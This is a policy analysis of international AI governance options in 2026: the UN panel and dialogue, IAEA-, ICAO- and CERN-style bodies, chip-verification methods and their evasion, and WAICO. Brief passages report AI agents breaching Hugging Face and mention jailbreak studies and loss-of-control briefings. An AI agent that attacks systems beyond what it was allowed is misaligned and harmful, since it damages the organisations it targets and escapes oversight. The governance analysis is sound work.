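The first Global Dialogue, held on 6 and 7 July, attracted more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). If all the delegations came from the UN's 193 members, only 30 members were absent, so the Dialogue brought in at least 88 of the 118 countries that had joined none of the earlier initiatives.

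The programme had four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, bridging AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Governments, companies and others had sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations.

The formal outcome of each Dialogue is a summary by its two co-chairs, who in 2026 came from El Salvador and Estonia. Governments don't negotiate or vote on the summary, so Costa Rica's request for shared terms and compatible incident reports by 2027 doesn't bind any government.

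Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, helped secure the creation of the panel and the Dialogue. He told Stokel-Walker that technology companies call for international action on safety but have "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" at the UN. People from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia did join a related AI commission, which the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched around the time of the Dialogue.

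### Comparison with the IPCC and the International AI Safety Report

The Advisory Body cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988, as a precedent for the Panel. The Panel more closely resembles the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs and which grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023.

| | UN Scientific Panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
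|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI | Climate change | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| Governments' role in the text | None | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers |
| Timing | Yearly, with briefs in between | Full assessment every five to eight years | About once a year |
| Main forum | Global Dialogue | UN climate negotiations | AI summits |

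IPCC scientists write the reports, but government delegates must agree on every line of the summary for policymakers. This makes it harder for a government to dispute the findings later. It also gives governments a chance to remove what they dislike. In 2014 they cut a summary's figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the figures stayed in the underlying report. Approval doesn't guarantee later support. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, two months after governments approved its summary.

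The AI Panel avoids this bargaining, which is one reason it could publish within months. The IPCC's last full cycle lasted from 2015 to 2023, and a report on AI that took that long would describe obsolete systems. But governments have not committed to the Panel's findings, so they can easily ignore them.

The IPCC's influence on treaties also depended on governments wanting to negotiate. They opened talks on a climate convention within months of the IPCC's first report in 1990 and adopted the treaty in 1992. The IPCC wrote its report on 1.5°C because the countries that adopted the Paris Agreement had asked for it. The AI Panel, by contrast, reports to a two-day discussion, which even an excellent report can't turn into a treaty negotiation.

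The AI Safety Report shows that experts can involve governments without giving them control over the text. The interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had 75 contributors, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The experts had full discretion over its content. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

The Panel cites the 2026 edition for several of its main points on safety, so the two reports are not independent opinions. One of these points is the "evidence dilemma", which means that governments may have to act before the evidence is clear because waiting for it could be too late. The UN report is still useful because it covers jobs, farming and languages, and because the Panel's members come from 37 countries, all of which could vote on the appointments.

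### Is the Panel independent?

Tech Policy Press, the website that published Stokel-Walker's article, also ran a critique headlined "The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence". The charge is worth taking seriously. When the General Assembly appointed the members, the British delegate urged them to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. The preliminary report gives the number of meetings but doesn't explain how members selected studies or settled disputes. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures. This matters because some members come from the private sector, and some of the report's evidence comes from companies' own accounts, such as Anthropic's description of what its Mythos model can do.

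In the Panel's defence, its members have formally promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The people who helped with drafting and editing answer to the Panel on content, and governments can't change the text. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the report's main value is how quickly experts from different countries reached a high degree of consensus. That consensus makes it unlikely that any one government shaped the findings, but it doesn't show whether the members were sceptical enough of what companies told them. Publishing the procedures, the disclosures and any serious disagreements would take little effort and address much of the criticism.

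### Is the UN too slow?

After the Global Digital Compact, the UN took 21 months to set up the Panel and receive its preliminary report. The Panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, that length would have grown between eightfold and fortyfold over the 21 months.

Governments caused most of the delay. They took 11 months to agree on the resolution and almost six more to appoint the members, who then produced their report in under five months. The Panel's brief on AI agents appeared ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, which is fast for a scientific assessment but much too late to serve as a warning.

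Working faster also makes mistakes more likely. The report's summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, while the main text gives the year as 1940 and limits the figure to the United States. The slip is harmless, but a longer review would catch errors like this.

Oweke thinks the events of 2026 have created political pressure but are unlikely to change what the UN does in the short run. Nighat Dad, who served on the Advisory Body, told Stokel-Walker that a few companies and the governments that host them control whether AI development slows down. On this view, even a much faster UN could not slow it, but the UN could give other countries more say in how AI affects them.

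### Openings in 2027 and 2028

The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, when the Panel will present its first full report. The session's co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Costa Rica and its supporters could use those talks to put incident reporting back on the agenda.

The General Assembly may change both bodies' mandates when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, during its session from September 2027 to September 2028. Any member state can propose a resolution to change them sooner. Countries can also form smaller coalitions, as France and Spain did on child safety with UNICEF, the UN's children's agency.

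Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thinks the UN should concentrate on problems that individual countries can't solve, and gives monitoring AI incidents as an example. A modest first step would be to restore the Advisory Body's idea of voluntary sharing and add a standard reporting form. Governments could compare lessons at the yearly meeting and send urgent warnings through a separate channel. Someone would have to pay for staff to handle the reports between meetings. The exchange would also include little from the companies with the most to report unless the United States cooperated, and Oweke calls winning the country over "an extremely uphill task".

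The Panel could help without a new mandate. It plans a brief on whether the tools for governing AI work, and could use that brief to compare what reporting laws require with the incidents that became public in other ways. The comparison would give governments better evidence for deciding what the two bodies should do next.

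## Choosing a model for a new international AI body

The UN's panel and Dialogue can study and discuss an AI failure, but neither can inspect a data centre or run an emergency response. People who want a body with such powers often use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Their proposed authority would be able to inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy their models. Carnegie Endowment instead expects several institutions to do overlapping jobs.

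### Two maps of the proposals

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, sorts 49 proposals into seven models. The two schemes fit together well when grouped by what each body would do.

| Function | Institution in Ho and colleagues | Model in the Institute's review | Precedents |
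|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the evidence | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building | IPCC |
| Agree on political aims | None | Political consensus-building and norm-setting | OECD, G20 |
| Set standards and help countries apply them | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Coordination of policy and regulation | ICAO; the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering |
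| Check and enforce compliance | The same organization might monitor compliance | Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA; the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
| Respond to emergencies | None | Stabilization and emergency response | Financial Stability Board |
| Do research together | AI Safety Project | International joint research | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |
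| Spread access to AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, a vaccine partnership |

Emergency response is very important for AI incidents, but Ho and colleagues propose no institution for it, and a review by the Institute for Law & AI found few proposals for one. Some proposals that the review lists under other models include parts of emergency response. Mulgan and colleagues suggested an observatory with a standardised global database of incidents. Chesterman proposed an agency that would determine who was responsible for an uncontrolled AI system and give early notice of emergencies. Gutierrez wanted a body that could issue alerts like Interpol's red notices. But the review found most proposals vague about how the new institution would work.

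### An inspectorate

The IAEA and the OPCW send inspectors to check whether governments comply with treaties. A country without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's records, their own measurements and footage from their cameras. If they find a violation, the agency can refer it to the UN Security Council, where politics may delay or prevent a response.

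On paper, the OPCW has a stronger power. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. No member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years.

The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year and the OPCW's is roughly €80 million. An AI inspectorate might have fewer sites to visit, but it would need engineers whom AI companies pay several times a UN salary.

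The weakest point of an AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA is that it would have to inspect the most powerful countries. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would do most of its work in the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. This would be more like the IAEA inspecting American and Russian weapons laboratories than anything it does now.

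The IAEA also grew slowly. Governments founded it in 1957, and it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. After 1968 it took a leading role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but it gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. The Institute for Law & AI cites Stewart's suggestion of a gentler model, the IAEA's advisory missions, in which outside experts assess whether a country's regulations are ready for a nuclear programme. A government about to host its first large AI data centres could invite a similar mission.

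### Standards and audits

ICAO writes aviation standards and audits whether governments apply them. It doesn't license pilots or airlines. Its auditors can record a "significant safety concern" if they find that a government may be unable to oversee its airlines properly. ICAO can't punish anyone, but other countries do. The US aviation regulator can ban the airlines of a country with such a concern, and China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet ICAO's standards.

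The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) runs on a little over C$100 million a year. It helps countries that do badly in its audits. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there.

An AI body of this kind could audit whether each country requires incident reports, makes developers preserve their logs and has an office that answers foreign warnings at night. It could do this without reading any company's secrets.

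A country can pass an audit without becoming much safer. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but they concede that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. International standards also take a long time to write. Ho and colleagues note that frontier models are outdated and widely available a year later, so auditors could certify that a country enforces good rules for obsolete models.

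### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues combine ICAO's audits with trade restrictions. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies:

1. The organization agrees on minimum standards with national regulators, companies and outside experts.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law. For example, it might license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations (a hundredth of California's threshold), as well as the company that trains it and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
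3. The organization audits the country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and then certifies the country or refuses.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them chips and other inputs.
5. In a stricter version, a country has to adopt these bans to be certified itself.

The last step deals with a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes effort, and each government would rather leave it to others. Here, every member's law already includes the punishment, so it applies unless governments act to stop it.

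Whether a country benefits from joining depends on which others have joined. For example, three hypothetical countries could face this choice under the stricter version. Country A has the frontier developers, Country B exports products that use AI, and Country C is small and mostly buys from the other two.

| Country | Yearly gain from AI trade | Yearly cost of membership |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 billion with B, $1 billion with C | $3 billion |
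| B | $5 billion with A, $2 billion with C | $1 billion |
| C | $300 million with A, $200 million with B | $600 million with its own regulator |

No country gains by joining alone. If A joined alone, it would lose all $7 billion of its trade and pay $3 billion for membership. But if A and B join together, both have reason to stay. A nets $3 billion a year as a member and would make only $1 billion outside by trading with C. B nets $4 billion as a member and would make $2 billion outside.

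C has now lost both its markets. Joining would restore $500 million of trade, which is less than the $600 million a year that C would spend on a regulator. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that the organization monitor companies on behalf of small countries that ask it to. If this cuts C's cost to $100 million, C would gain by joining.

Once all three are members, they trade as much as they did before the organization existed, but they spend $4.1 billion a year on membership. So the scheme is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $4.1 billion of harm a year.

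The scheme could also collapse. Suppose A decides that the rules actually cost it $8 billion a year by slowing its developers down. That is more than its $7 billion of trade, so it leaves. B then leaves too, because it can make $5 billion outside with A but would net only $1 billion inside with C. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key market could set off such a cascade. Smuggling would weaken the scheme less visibly. If C could keep 90 per cent of its trade by using AI services through intermediaries, it would make $450 million outside, more than the $400 million it would net as a member.

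National regulators would deal with their own companies, so foreign officials would see fewer secrets than under an IAEA-style system. The standards could still reveal some, since a rule about a dangerous training method has to describe the method. A government could recommend a standard without giving the technical reason, as governments do when they pass intelligence to the IAEA without revealing their sources, but other countries would find the recommendation less persuasive.

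### A joint laboratory

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators together. It now has about two dozen members and spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year. It has no authority over anyone else's research.

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe would give leading researchers computing power, engineers and access to companies' models to work out how to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. Such a laboratory could also reconstruct serious incidents. With the right agreements, it might spend months rerunning a model like the one METR could not test after the Hugging Face breach.

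Getting those agreements is the weakest point. A company that lets outsiders study its newest model risks having them copy it or learn how to build one like it. To reduce this risk, Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers could develop many safety tests through the same kind of access that customers have, and that those who study a model's inner workings may be able to use an older one. Neither approach would help much after an incident, because investigators would need the model that failed.

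The project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models. Kaushik and Korda, who are critics of a crash programme, argue that AI safety has no single goal comparable to building a bomb.

The equipment for an AI version of CERN would be expensive and would age quickly. LAION, an open-source AI group, called for a public facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost at least $3 billion, and they might be out of date within a few years. By contrast, CERN's main accelerator still runs in a tunnel that opened in 1989.

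Some proposals go much further. Miotti's, for example, would create the world's only advanced AI laboratory and forbid everyone else to train models above a set size. It would also need an inspectorate to make sure that nobody else trained such models.

### An emergency-response body

An emergency body would receive warnings, pass them on, and help governments act together while a failure is still spreading. The Institute for Law & AI points to the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, and to WHO's power to declare an international health emergency.

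This is probably the cheapest design. Three duty desks staffed around the clock need about 500 hours of work a week, or 15 people, allowing for holidays and sick leave. At an assumed $200,000 per person, the staff would cost $3 million a year. Technical analysts, secure communications and regular drills might multiply that several times, but the total would still be far below the IAEA's budget.

The staff could ask every frontier developer to search its logs, send experts to a country that requests them, and keep a shared list of affected servers. They could not switch off a server or order a company to withdraw a model. The body's weak point is that it would depend on companies to report and on governments to act. Bremmer and Suleyman would give a similar board more power and have it block uploads of highly dangerous models. That board would have to act early, since a model cannot be recalled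 once thousands of people have downloaded it.

Another concern, raised by the Institute for Law & AI, is that an international response may come too late to contain an AI system that is already deployed. But even a late response could help a victim like Hugging Face find out whose agents had attacked it.

### What inspectors could verify

To check an agreement that limits how developers train powerful models, inspectors would have to find the chips and then establish what the chips were used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to working. Inspectors can already find chips fairly well, but they cannot yet reliably establish what the chips were used for.

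| What inspectors want to know | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Does a declared data centre hold the chips it should? | Site visits | Usable now |
| Is there a large undeclared data centre? | Electricity use, heat images, trade records | Usable now for rough detection |
| Is a data centre training AI or doing other work? | Software that recognises patterns in power and network use | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
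| Has a chip moved to another country? | Timing its replies to trusted servers | Near-term |
| Did a training run stay below an agreed limit? | Meters inside chips, cryptographic records of training | Needs research |
| Can governments jointly block a training run? | Chips that start only with every party's digital signature | Speculative |

The timing method works because no signal can travel faster than light. If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Researchers estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

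Software that recognises AI training has reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests, but most of its alarms could still be false if undeclared training is rare. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 large jobs in a country's data centres are undeclared training runs, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind of job correctly. It flags 95 of the undeclared runs and 495 of the other jobs, so only about one alarm in six is correct. A developer that disguised its training would be even harder to catch, and Ansari found no systematic tests of deliberate evasion.

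Meters inside chips would give much stronger evidence, but chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop them and about four more years to get them into wide use. If work started now, the meters would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. They may matter less by then, because developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, and a company can secretly train a large model and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below the legal limit. China is also trying to make its own advanced chips, which would give other countries less influence over their design.

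Ansari argues that the meters only need to leave evidence of tampering for inspectors to find, not be impossible to defeat. The IAEA works to the same standard. Remote off-switches raise a harder political problem, because few governments would buy chips that a foreign power could disable.

None of these methods would have exposed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was using its own chips in the ordinary way, so counting them would have revealed nothing wrong. An incident inspectorate would need access to a company's logs and staff, and would have to check that the company had reported everything it should.

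### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Nuclear inspectors can weigh what they are looking for. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough that someone might be able to make a bomb. If a plant's stock is short by that much, something has gone wrong. But someone who steals an AI model makes a copy and leaves the original in place, so checking for missing stock would not reveal the theft.

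Inspectors can count chips instead. Suppose a country declares 100,000 and has secretly moved 2,000 of them. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8 per cent.

If the country has moved only 100 chips, the chance of detection falls to about 26 per cent. The check would probably expose a secret project to train a frontier model, which takes thousands of chips, but it could easily miss a stolen copy, which takes far fewer to run.

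Hatz describes a similar split in the research. Sastry and colleagues see chips as the nearest thing AI has to uranium, but chips emit no radiation that a detector could pick up, and anyone can copy a model once its weights are public, which is not true of uranium. Baker is more hopeful and thinks governments could reduce the difficulty of verification to a level they have managed before, if they focus on hardware and develop the methods in time.

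The political history of nuclear control may be more useful than the technical comparison. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in America's lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that the leading AI powers have reached that point. China would probably see an agreement that froze today's ranking in AI the way the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

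### The calls of 2026 and the sceptics

The summer's breaches revived interest in the nuclear model. On 16 September, a week before world leaders gathered in New York, AFP reported that a candidate to succeed Guterres wanted nuclear-style rules for AI (*Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). The next day, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed dangers from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI.

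Robinson had already taken this position in a statement that The Elders, a group of former leaders, published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In it, Robinson called for binding rules that all countries agree on, because voluntary agreements between companies and a few governments were not enough. The OPCW's record supports part of the case. Its inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last declared chemical weapons stockpile had been destroyed. But they had a list of stockpiles to work through, and a factory can't restore destroyed nerve gas from a copy, as a developer could with a deleted AI model.

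The National University of Singapore's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* calls for governments to draw up a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It argues that companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny, and that without deliberate action AI will widen existing gaps in computing power, data and bargaining strength. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report with many Chinese contributors, also favours a global system, with the UN at its centre.

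In October, Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI was unlikely and that verifying a comprehensive ban would be technically almost impossible (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). He cited the secrecy of advanced work, the number of users, and how easily AI spreads into other systems. Kozyulin is right about a comprehensive ban, which would require inspectors to find every copy of every forbidden model. His objection is weaker against a limit on very large training runs, because inspectors can at least look for the data centres.

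*Global AI Governance and the United Nations* warns the UN against creating a broad AI agency without a specific mandate. This is a stronger objection to the 2026 proposals, because "nuclear-style rules" could mean bans, licences, inspections or a duty to report accidents. Governments can't judge what an agency would cost or which secrets it would see until someone chooses among these options.

### What needs a treaty

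An international body needs a treaty to do things that governments could otherwise refuse. Much of the work on incidents doesn't require that authority.

| Function | Could it start without a treaty? | Possible starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Common definitions and report forms | Yes | OECD |
| Emergency desk | Yes, if countries send warnings voluntarily | An existing organization that already works around the clock |
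| Audits of national rules | Yes, for countries that invite them | A group of willing governments |
| Trade bans on uncertified countries | Yes, through each member's own law | The largest markets |
| Joint safety research | Yes, on a small scale | The network of government AI testing bodies |
| A duty to warn other countries | No, if it is to bind them in law | New treaty |
| Inspections that a country can't refuse | No | New treaty, plus national laws that bind companies |
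| A ban on some kinds of AI development | No, if it is to bind every member | New treaty |

Governments have set up international financial bodies without a treaty. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) this way in 1989, and it has its offices at the OECD in Paris. The Financial Stability Board has no treaty either, and the Bank for International Settlements in Basel houses and funds it. Trager and colleagues think AI certification could also work without a treaty, because each member would enforce it through its own trade law. Members would still have to reconcile their trade bans with existing trade agreements.

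*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a treaty proposal, describes the most ambitious option. The treaty would not restrict low-risk AI and would require licences for riskier systems. Only an international laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop AI with the most extreme risks until sufficient safeguards existed. The rules for the two lower risk levels could build on national laws, but the rules for the two higher levels would need agreement from almost every country with advanced chips, and inspectors to check compliance.

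For incidents, an emergency desk with a shared report form is the sensible first step, because it is cheap and doesn't require any government to open its laboratories. Audits could follow once enough countries have reporting laws to audit. An inspectorate will take longest to set up, so governments that may want one in the 2030s should pay for research on chip meters now. Meanwhile, they could practise inspections at data centres whose owners volunteer.

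## Deciding who belongs and who is in charge

An emergency desk needs members, and they have to agree on who runs it. Governments are trying three arrangements at once: a body that any country can join, a club of willing states, and a deal between the United States and China. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes movement on all three during the UN's high-level week in September 2026.

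| | Universal body | Club of willing states | US-China deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | High, since every country can take part | Limited to the countries that join | Low outside the two countries |
| Speed | The UN took 21 months to set up its panel and receive a first report | Faster if the members already agree | Six days from proposal to announcement, but no public sign of a working channel by December |
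| Expertise | Broad, including knowledge of local languages | Strong if members have testing laboratories | Strong on frontier models |
| Access to developers | Only through the developers' own governments | Some developers have endorsed a club's principles | Best, since the two countries produced 94 of 107 notable models in 2025 |

The deal between two powers looks less attractive to a third country. If an American company's AI agent broke into a bank in Barbados, the deal would not oblige either government to tell Barbados. Barbados would have a seat in a universal body, but the evidence would still be on a server in California. A smaller group of countries can choose members that trust each other, but this usually means leaving out the rivals whose warnings it would most need.

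### What governments told the Security Council

On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency that month, argued that the subject belongs before the Council because AI gives more people the expertise for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons.

Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that three AI company executives, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic), briefed the members. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN Scientific Panel, also spoke.

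The briefers made similar requests on incidents. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio wanted a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman called for fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share threats. Amodei put more emphasis on narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and on ways for states to verify what frontier models can do. According to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), Bengio also called for governments to license frontier AI, which the Panel itself may not recommend.

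The governments' positions differed much more. France's foreign minister urged countries to write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Britain's foreign secretary wanted AI companies to be more transparent and governments to be better prepared for AI accidents. China asked for cooperation that gives development and security equal weight, and The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes China's position as a call for shared global governance.

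Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said that rapid progress was not a reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls, and any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus.

In practice, the American and Russian positions both leave control with national governments. Either country can veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council is unlikely to found an AI agency. But the United States doesn't object to every exchange of information. Three days after the meeting, it announced its incident channel with China. American officials appear to accept sharing warnings, as long as no international body gains authority over American companies.

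### Two coalitions

Two groups of countries have published their own calls. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier models, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). By the same date, 17 states and ten AI developers had endorsed the Paris Call for AI Security, which came out of a summit hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. On 23 November, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders supported it.

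The Paris Call has the support of fewer governments, but it also has the support of developers, who hold the logs. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports Macron's argument that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a market, which could put pressure on developers that stay out. Few large developers could ignore that condition if the EU adopted it, but if only a few small countries did, a developer might stop selling there.

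### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face disclosed its breach, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed it a year earlier and will host it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). It is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

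The first signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) put the number of founding members at 38.

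SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the 37 countries that had signed by the end of July and cites a Chinese estimate that together they have nearly half the world's territory and population. National population figures add up to about 40 per cent of the world total. The list does not include the United States, India or any EU member.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. It limits WAICO to civilian AI and gives it six functions:

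- matching members that need AI with members that can supply it
- helping countries build up their ability to use AI
- coordinating strategies, rules and technical standards
- supporting joint research and open-source AI
- promoting global governance of AI in line with the UN's work
- cooperating with other international organizations

None of these mentions incidents. One of the agreement's purposes is to address AI risks collectively, which is broad enough to cover incident sharing but doesn't require it. According to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute lists deepfake detection and the response to cross-border AI attacks among WAICO's core functions, but neither appears in Magliveras's account. The Council, WAICO's decision-making body, can create subsidiary bodies, so it could still set up a group on incidents without amending the agreement.

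The Council needs two-thirds of all members for a quorum. It tries to decide by consensus, and if that fails, it decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20, and 14 votes could pass a decision. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just under two-thirds of 20.) With 38 members, the figures would be 26 and 18. Each country has one vote regardless of its size, so 18 small countries could outvote China.

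Money may matter more than Council votes, because a member that pays for most of the training courses will have a good deal of influence over what they teach. Members will pay according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council can adjust contributions for a country's level of development. It can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the gift doesn't distort WAICO's purposes, and WAICO may earn income from its projects.

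The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature gave the first approval in November, so WAICO could begin once two more countries ratify, even if the rest are still deciding. Two of the three members would then be a quorum. Magliveras worries that such an organization would be little more than a bilateral arrangement, and that some members might leave if others didn't join. Departing members would have to give a year's notice and pay what they owed.

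### China's case and its critics

China presents WAICO as an answer to developing countries' demand for a share in AI. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, describes it as a way to close the gap between countries with the technology and those without it. The offer has some substance, since China has promised training for developing countries, cooperation centres in other regions and an AI weather-warning system. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that at the UN dialogue in July, American officials warned that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials promoted cheap open-source models as a public good. The Chinese argument is more useful to a government that can't afford American models.

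CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) collects the views of three experts. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, thinks China wants to spread a model in which states control information without much restraint from human rights law. On this view, WAICO can help spread that model without replacing any existing body, by training officials and coordinating standards until China's approach looks like normal practice. Members can then promote that approach at the UN.

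Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, sees less of a plan behind WAICO. To Blablová, it so far looks like a collection of projects that China already runs with individual countries. It may mostly give China reliable support for its positions at the UN and openings for Chinese AI. Blablová also sees why countries join. American policy on access to advanced models has changed quickly and confusingly, so China may seem the steadier partner.

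Even if both criticisms prove right, membership may not be a mistake for a country like Zambia, which gets training it would otherwise have to buy. Safety is a harder question. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. Many of these models are open-weight, so their developers can't see what goes wrong. Hospitals, banks and ministries in WAICO's member countries would have the evidence of failures. If the Council asked them to report what they see, WAICO could collect information that neither Beijing nor the Chinese developers have. That would work only if members were willing to report faults in products from China, WAICO's host, and China let them.

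### Bridgetown and the Manchester Compact

The UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. They kept military AI off the agenda and did not plan to negotiate a text.

Guterres asked governments at the summit for a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants it within a year, with independent and credible oversight. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't apply the measures alone. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described it as something countries can use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty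 or regulation.

Guterres said that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another. The framework's outline doesn't list incident reporting separately, so the governments that write the "transparency requirements" will decide whether to include it. Independent oversight is also hard to reconcile with a voluntary framework, because a government that never agreed to be judged can ignore a published finding that its country's safeguards are weak.

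The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity mostly urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's ability to build and manage AI. Participants also asked for stronger institutions to respond to AI risks, particularly in poorer countries.

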